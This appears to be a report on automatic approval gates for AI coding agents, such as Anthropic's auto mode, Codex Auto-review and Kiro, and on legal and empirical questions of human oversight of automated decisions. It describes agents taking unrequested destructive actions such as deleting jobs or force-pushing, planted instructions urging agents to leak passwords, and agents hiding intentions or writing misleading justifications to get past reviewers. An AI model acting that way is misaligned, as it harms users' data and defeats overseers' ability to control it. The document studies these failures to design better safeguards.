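Auto mode is Anthropic's version of the idea, and Anthropic illustrates the March 2026 design with cases from its own incident log. In one of them, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and issued a command to delete it. In auto mode, the command would go through these steps:

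1. **Allow rules.** A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and the user's own rules can add more. Deleting a job isn't on the list. If the user had allowed all shell commands, auto mode would set that rule aside, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the second model. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force.
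2. **Project files.** Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, since the user can review them in version control. This command isn't a file edit, so it continues.
3. **The fast stage.** A classifier, which in March was the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from written instructions, answers with a single token: "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it answers "no", the command runs.
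4. **The reasoning stage.** If the answer is "yes", the classifier gets the same text again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. It checks the command against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. It blocks this command because the user never named the job, which might belong to somebody else.

The two stages of Anthropic's system differ only in the last instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all the computation from the first. Most actions pass the fast first stage, and the system uses reasoning only on the rest.

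The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command would do, however the agent has packaged it. It assesses the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and it treats several commands joined together as one action. The March version had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as destroying data, sending it to places not on a trusted list, weakening security and skipping review. The trusted list initially contained only the codebase the user was working in, and a company could add its own servers and storage.

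### What the classifier doesn't read

The March classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and edits the agent proposes. Auto mode removed everything the agent had written to explain itself, because the classifier might accept unfounded claims. For example, an agent trying to finish a task might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the user.

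Auto mode also kept tool results, such as the text of web pages and files, out of the classifier's input, because an attacker can plant instructions in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier isn't given the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere. The agent does read tool results, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

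In the cluster example, this means the classifier will sometimes block a correct deletion. Its input doesn't include the list of jobs, so it can't distinguish a job name the agent found there from one the agent made up.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to determine what the user has authorised.

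When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again before its report goes back. If the later check finds a problem, the first agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

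### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested both stages on the ordinary and dangerous actions mentioned earlier, and on synthetic attempts to leak data. It calls the real dangerous actions "overeager" because the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| Test set | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
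| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can turn a block into an approval but can't catch a dangerous action that the fast stage let through.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the reasoning stage removes about 810 false blocks and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. The stage is worth having if a dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 7,800 false blocks.

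A false block usually means one retry, so 780 of them might still do less harm than a damaged production database. But users would soon go back to bypassing a gate that stopped one harmless call in twelve. A company could get some of both benefits by making the fast stage's refusal final for irreversible actions and using the reasoning stage for everything else. This is a version of the earlier idea that thresholds should vary with severity.

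The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the gate missed about nine. The true rate for actions like these could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused each one or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. One user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as consent to a force push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. This kind of mistake is less likely when the action is leaking data to an unknown server, which may be why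 the miss rate was lower on the synthetic set.

### What happens after a block

A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer route, but not a way around the restriction. Because the agent can continue, false blocks are tolerable in long sessions. If each harmless call independently has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. Few people would use a tool that stopped each time that happened.

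The limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session catch an agent that keeps trying after being blocked. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session would reach twenty false blocks after about 5,000 harmless calls. With the fast stage alone, it would reach twenty after about 235. If false blocks were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in sixteen million, so three false blocks in a row almost always have a common cause. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

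Users can't change either limit. When a session reaches one, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Unattended runs have no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached a limit, but now it blocks the action and lets the agent continue with other work. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier fails to return a usable result.

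A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the message has to be specific. "You can force-push" leaves the block in place because it doesn't name the branch. Permission normally covers one action, so the next force push needs its own approval. Users can also add restrictions, such as telling the agent not to push code. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and it can lose a restriction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

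### Rules that no score can override

Some actions should stay blocked no matter how safe the classifier rates them. Anthropic's configuration guide describes three kinds of block, which differ in what enforces them and whether a user's request can lift them.

| Kind of block | What enforces it | Can a specific request from the user lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | A pattern match before the classifier runs | No |
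| Hard deny | The classifier | No |
| Soft deny | The classifier | Yes |

Force pushes and production deployments are soft denials by default. Sending private data outside is a hard denial, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A hard denial has no exceptions, but a model still has to interpret its wording and can misjudge whether a command falls under it. A deny rule doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it matches commands as written, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" won't match a push with an extra option between the two words. For actions that must never happen, a company should also use a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a command can reach, however it is worded.

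Companies also have to choose which kind of rule to set. A developer can cancel a company's soft denial by adding an exception, but can't remove a hard denial or a deny rule that the company has set centrally.

If Claude Code recognises an attempt to delete a whole home directory or the root of the file system, no allow rule can approve the command, and by default the classifier doesn't decide either. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. The check can miss some deletions, so a sandbox helps here too.

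### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode was optional in March. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). By late September, a new version had made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law keep manual approval as their default.

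The October change extends automatic approval beyond Claude Code, but the published test results cover only Claude Code. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that were as serious as deleting production data, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and rates among flagged sessions don't measure how common such actions are overall.

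Claude Code's approval system has changed since March, so the earlier miss rates may no longer apply. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and also reads the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a codebase is public before the agent sends code there. Anthropic also had outside companies attack the system and strengthened it where the attacks succeeded.

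In March, pushing code directly to a project's main branch was an example of something auto mode would block by default. The current version allows it unless another rule applies, such as the one against leaking passwords. A company that wants a person to approve these pushes has to add its own rule.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and Auto-review considers only requests to act outside it. In Trębacz and colleagues' earlier breakdown of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Auto-review denied seven of those requests, and the agent stopped to ask the user only three times.

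In tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but the two rates are hard to compare because Anthropic's test cases came from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier did much better on synthetic cases, although those involved data leaks.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% would be false blocks if the users had been right to approve them, but some may have been bad requests that users approved by mistake. Like the 97% approval rate for human users, this rate doesn't show whether the reviewer is careful, because that depends on how often it refuses the few requests it should refuse.

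OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the results of tool calls and the updates that the agent writes for the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. In the cluster example, it could see where the job's name came from. But planted instructions and persuasive explanations can also reach the reviewer. Anthropic found that the extra text made its classifier worse, but this may not be true of Auto-review, which uses a different model and different instructions.

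A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

OpenAI advises companies that send too many routine requests to the reviewer to change the sandbox first, for example by giving the agent a folder for temporary files. This seems sensible because an agent with write access to one extra folder can do only limited damage there, whereas a reviewer that learns to approve a common type of request may approve a dangerous one that looks similar.

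### Asking the user when the model is unsure

On November 10, 2026, Amazon launched "Approve for me" in Kiro. Its reviewing model approves an action, blocks it, or refers it to the user if it can't reach a decision. In terms of the earlier cost rule, referral is a middle option between approving and blocking.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
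| What skips the model | Read-only actions and most project edits | Actions inside the sandbox | Read-only actions and most project edits |
| Possible answers | Approve or block | Approve or block | Approve, block or ask |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn | 3 blocked steps in a row |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user | Codex stops the turn | Kiro asks the user |

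During a week of use inside Amazon, existing rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It sent about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user and blocked under 1%, which makes about 60 questions and fewer than 30 blocks per 10,000 total actions. Users' own rules may require additional prompts. Under the old system, Kiro asked about 1,580 times per 10,000 actions, though in a different sample. Giri and Raina report that half of the reviews took less than a second.

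Sixty questions are few enough that users might read them properly. But the arrangement works only if the model is unsure about the actions that users need to check, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. If the model wrongly considers an action safe, it goes ahead without the user being asked. Giri and Raina give no miss rate, so we can't tell how often this happens.

Kiro's rules are simpler than Claude Code's. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, the strictest matching rule applies no matter who wrote it, so a developer can't create an exception to a company's prohibition. The agent can never change its own permission files. If the reviewing model is unavailable, Kiro asks the user about the actions the model would have reviewed.

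### Where the makers still want a person to check

None of the three companies offers a guarantee. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who bypass all the checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every command carefully. It recommends that users still review important changes to production systems themselves. Kiro users are advised to keep deny rules for anything that must never run, and to turn on the sandbox to limit what a wrongly approved command can reach.

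Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers could mislead Auto-review into approving a command. They also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

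Even an honest agent can make mistakes that these gates aren't designed to catch. An edit that introduces a bug into a project file usually skips the second model, and the classifier would have no reason to block it if the user had asked for the edit. The finished code still needs the kind of checks that Meta and Vercel use. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run auto mode by default, and their engineers review the resulting pull requests.

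## Keeping a person in charge of consequential decisions

If a bank's software wrongly refuses a mortgage, the applicant may lose a house and never learn why, while a developer loses only a few seconds when auto mode blocks a harmless command. Some people therefore want a person to make decisions as consequential as mortgage approvals, however accurate the software is. They think a bank owes its applicants more than a low error rate, a view they can hold without believing that people are more accurate than software.

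### What a low error rate leaves out

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a woman in Germany whom the court calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions. Those clients generally don't have the details of the score, so they couldn't have explained it to her either.

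The first argument for having a person decide is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Companies remain responsible for decisions they automate. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that they must still protect personal data when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. But suing a company is slow and expensive. An employee who has to give reasons for refusing someone could correct a mistake within days.

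OQ also needed a way to contest the refusal, which requires reasons she can dispute and a person with the power to change the outcome. If she appealed to the same software with the same data, she would get the same answer.

A person may also have information that the software lacks. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software flags a driver for fraud because she cancelled thirty trips in a day, but she cancelled them because the police had closed the road to the airport. The software can assign 99% confidence to the flag and still be wrong, because its data doesn't include the closure. A reviewer who rereads the same data will probably make the same mistake, so the advantage of human review comes mostly from asking the driver.

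In decisions about people, too, an average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. If software wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 benefit claims, the error rate is 1%. But if 60 of those errors fall on the 500 claimants with irregular earnings, the rate is 12% for them and about 0.4% for everyone else. This is a good reason for human oversight but a weaker reason for human review of each case, because a reviewer who reads one claim at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. An auditor who compares groups would find it quickly.

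The cost rule can include all these harms if someone assigns each of them a cost. Defenders of human judgment object that the company saves the reviewer's time while the claimant, who never agreed to that exchange, suffers the harm from any error.

### Three ways to involve a person

Companies use "human in the loop" for arrangements that give people very different amounts of control. The differences are clearest in what happens when the person does nothing.

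| Arrangement | What happens if the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | The proposal doesn't take effect | A doctor must sign each refusal of treatment |
| A person can intervene | The automated decision stands | An applicant can appeal to a member of staff |
| A person sets the rules and audits the results | Errors continue until an audit finds them | Meta's engineers choose which runbooks qualify |

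Relying on appeals protects only the people who appeal. If software wrongly refuses 100 people and 20 of them appeal successfully, the other 80 are still refused. Appeals can also take years. Complaints from 171 French Uber drivers about automated account deactivations between 2018 and 2022 led to a fine only in August 2026. People whose income depends on such a decision therefore have a strong reason to want a person involved before it takes effect.

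Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements let a person intervene, but a model could meet both while refusing thousands of loan applications that nobody had looked at. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

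### What EU data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. Most of the gates described so far fall outside the rule because they approve actions such as deleting unused code, which aren't decisions about people.

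The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards. In practice, a company that qualifies for an exception can let software decide, provided a person can intervene afterwards.

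In OQ's case, SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loans in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, and applicants would lose their right to an explanation from the one company able to give it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

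The ruling matters for any gate that passes a score to a person. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and a clerk signs every letter but changes the outcome in only five cases. The software's recommendation still determines the outcome in 99.5% of them. EU data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). As with the permission prompts, high agreement alone doesn't show whether the clerk was careful. The bank would need other evidence, such as how long the clerk spent on each file and what the clerk had read.

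Uber failed to produce such evidence in a Dutch case brought by four drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention in three of the four deactivations, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

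The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over the French drivers' complaints, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, and hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practices but appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

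People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo notes that a company claiming a trade secret must put that claim to the regulator or a court instead of simply withholding the explanation. Companies therefore need to keep records detailed enough to explain a particular refusal, because a confidence score alone doesn't explain it.

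### The change the EU is considering

The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, the fact that a person could make a decision just as effectively can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that Uber would have had a stronger defence under the new wording. The institute represents workers' interests, but its reading of the change seems right.

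The proposal isn't law yet, and as of December 2026 Article 22 still applies in its original form. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it expects to do in February.

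### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will separately require companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

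These duties mostly require that a person *can* intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exemptions for police and border control.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Council approved changes to the Act in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide rule on automated decisions about people.

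### The UK's move from prohibition to challenge

The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, companies there may automate significant decisions about people if they provide safeguards. The ICO describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

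The new articles are in the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR. A company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The articles don't define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. The ICO published draft guidance in March, but on November 13 its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

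The UK approach makes routine decisions cheaper, and people who know their rights and have time to use them may lose little. It is worse for the 80 in the earlier example who never appeal. A company can reduce that gap by having staff review a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody has challenged.

### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

Another approach lets software approve requests but requires a person to make any refusal. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies this idea to health insurance. When a doctor requests authorisation for a treatment, the insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify the care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the request and the patient's history and circumstances. Read literally, that requirement could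 also cover approvals, but the explicit ban on software covers only denials, delays and modifications.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests in a month and should approve 9,000 of them. Its software approves 8,000, 40 of them by mistake, and sends the other 2,000 to clinicians. At 20 minutes a case, the clinicians need about 670 hours, compared with 3,300 if they reviewed everything. The insurer pays for 40 treatments it could have refused, and no patient is denied care by software alone.

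The rule suits health insurance partly because a doctor has already judged that the patient needs the treatment. An automatic approval leaves that judgment in place, but an automatic refusal would override the only human judgment in the case. A wrongful refusal can also harm the patient's health, whereas a wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money.

In the example, 48% of the requests that reach the clinicians deserve refusal, compared with 10% of all requests, so clinicians may start to expect refusals. To counter this, they could record their own view before seeing the software's score. The insurer also needs enough clinicians, because patients waiting for a decision go without treatment, just as they would after a refusal.

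UK law has a similar asymmetry in policing. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, an automated decision by a law-enforcement body counts as significant only if it affects the person adversely. The UK GDPR covers significant effects of any kind, so its rules also apply to an automatic loan approval.

An automatic gate should usually block an AI agent's command in doubtful cases, because a false block usually means only a retry and often no person has judged the command before it reaches the gate. The same applies to payments to unfamiliar suppliers and access to customer records, where a wrongful approval may harm people who weren't party to the request. Anthropic's advice to review important production changes by hand is consistent with this.

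So a person should make whichever decision would do more harm if it were wrong, especially if nobody can undo it. Wrongly taking a child from a family and wrongly leaving the child there can both do lasting damage, so software shouldn't make either decision.

### When the signature becomes a formality

Critics reply that requiring a person's signature doesn't ensure that the person makes a decision. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, barely enough to read a summary. At that pace, the company pays for a review that gives applicants almost no benefit. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

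Human review that is only a formality can be worse than openly automatic approval. The company can point to the employee's signature when someone complains, and the employee takes the blame for an outcome they had no real chance to change. The applicant may also lose legal protection, since the safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved.

Defenders of human judgment answer that the requirement has to set conditions for the review as well as demand a signature. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each case could handle 24 a day. In the insurance example, reviewing all 10,000 requests at that pace would take about 21 full-time clinicians, but reviewing only the 2,000 that the software didn't approve would take about four. Automatically approving the easy cases can therefore pay for proper review of the rest, as long as the company doesn't use all the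 savings to cut staff.

According to Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A company can formally grant that authority and still discourage people from using it. If agreeing with the software takes one click but overruling it takes a written explanation and a manager's consent, tired reviewers will agree. Agreeing and overruling should take about the same effort, and no reviewer should have a target for how often to agree.

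Some arguments for human judgment don't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. OQ would have been better off with a person who could explain and reconsider the refusal, even if that person were no more accurate than the score. But a prompt appeal to someone with real authority could give her much of that benefit without a person deciding every case. To justify human review of every case beforehand, its defenders also need evidence that reviewers with enough time and authority prevent serious mistakes.

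## How well human reviewers catch bad proposals

When a company ends human review, it loses protection only against the bad proposals that a reviewer would stop and the automatic gate would approve. Companies that use a second AI model believe there are few of these. Defenders of human judgment reply that reviewers would catch many if they had enough time and authority.

### One dangerous command among many

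Anthropic measured the overlap in the study behind its August 2026 decision to make auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

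The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the testers had both checked every command and either could refuse it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

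The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. The gap is unlikely to be chance, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too. The cost rule should therefore use a catch rate of about 5% for commands the classifier would approve.

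The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from repeated prompts, but part of the fall may come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

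*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that a gate can become less safe when it asks for more approvals. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent issues ten dangerous commands in a session, and the user catches 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those after that. If the gate escalates 50 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, the user catches about 1.4 of them on average. If it escalates 200, with all ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the user catches about 0.8.

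### How far the result carries

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting everything in a temporary environment does no real damage. A developer whose own production database was at risk would probably read more carefully, though the study can't show how much more.

In other ways the testers had an easy job, because they knew someone was evaluating them and the commands were plainly dangerous. In real use, dangerous commands are often harder to spot. For example, a force push can seem to follow from a request to clean up a branch.

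The commands here may also have been easier to classify than real ones, since the classifier missed only 11% of them, compared with 17% of real overeager actions in March. Anthropic employees had refused some of those real actions, so people do stop dangerous commands at work, and they may have caught some that the classifier missed. The share of dangerous commands that only a person catches could therefore be higher in practice than 6 in 1,053.

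Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. Developers who caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did would catch 54%, and auto mode would still catch far more.

### What happened in real sessions

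Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The gap held at every level of severity. The comparison avoids the artificial setting, but the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and a model did the grading.

A difference in flagging alone could produce this gap. Suppose each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,600 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. A fair comparison would measure serious harm as a share of *all* sessions, preferably with the mode assigned at random. Human graders should also check a sample, in case the model grades the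 two kinds of session differently.

In the tester study, people approved nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Even at face value, the harm rate in real manual sessions was only 2.6 times the rate in auto mode sessions. Real users may be more careful than the testers were, or the two groups of sessions may differ too much to compare.

### What approval rates can't show

Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March figures and 97% according to its August figures. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't show how well users catch the dangerous ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99.9% of requests, almost the same as someone who approves everything.

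To measure how often its reviewers catch bad proposals, a company needs proposals it knows are bad. It could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally show reviewers a fake dangerous request that can't run.

Many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users are good at detecting danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and notes that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file edits show much more.

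Even a careful reviewer sometimes can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on their files (some reports involve both). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

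A long series of approvals is also poor evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learns a user's preferences from these approvals could treat careless ones as standing permission for similar actions.

Some users replace approval prompts with another kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching the work and stepping in if it goes wrong. That seems plausible, as the most common reason for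 interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. But an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

### A test with plain-language prompts

People did much better in an independent experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them.

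One group of 34 people decided on every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a model had escalated. These included all seven unrequested actions, and the group blocked 53.9% of those seven.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about all 18 actions | Approved by people asked about the 10 escalated actions |
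|---|---:|---:|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |

Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because a traveller may welcome a call to the airport. The first group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions other than that call.

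In the cost rule's worked example, review is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than about a fifth of bad changes, or slightly more if they reject more good work. Anthropic's testers caught less than that, while Yan's participants caught well over it. Yan's experiment had at most 18 prompts, each describing an action in ordinary words, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had reason to keep looking. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most, but together they suggest that the design of the review strongly affects the catch rate.

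Asking reviewers fewer questions didn't clearly improve their decisions. The second group, which was asked fewer, spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with about 8 for the first, but did no better. The difference in their results could be due to chance. This matters for products such as Kiro that send users only the doubtful cases, because escalating a bad action is safe only if the user refuses it.

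A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. Their rules and decisions together blocked only 40%. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company can't judge how well a permission system protects users by how in control they feel.

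### Human reviewers add more in code review

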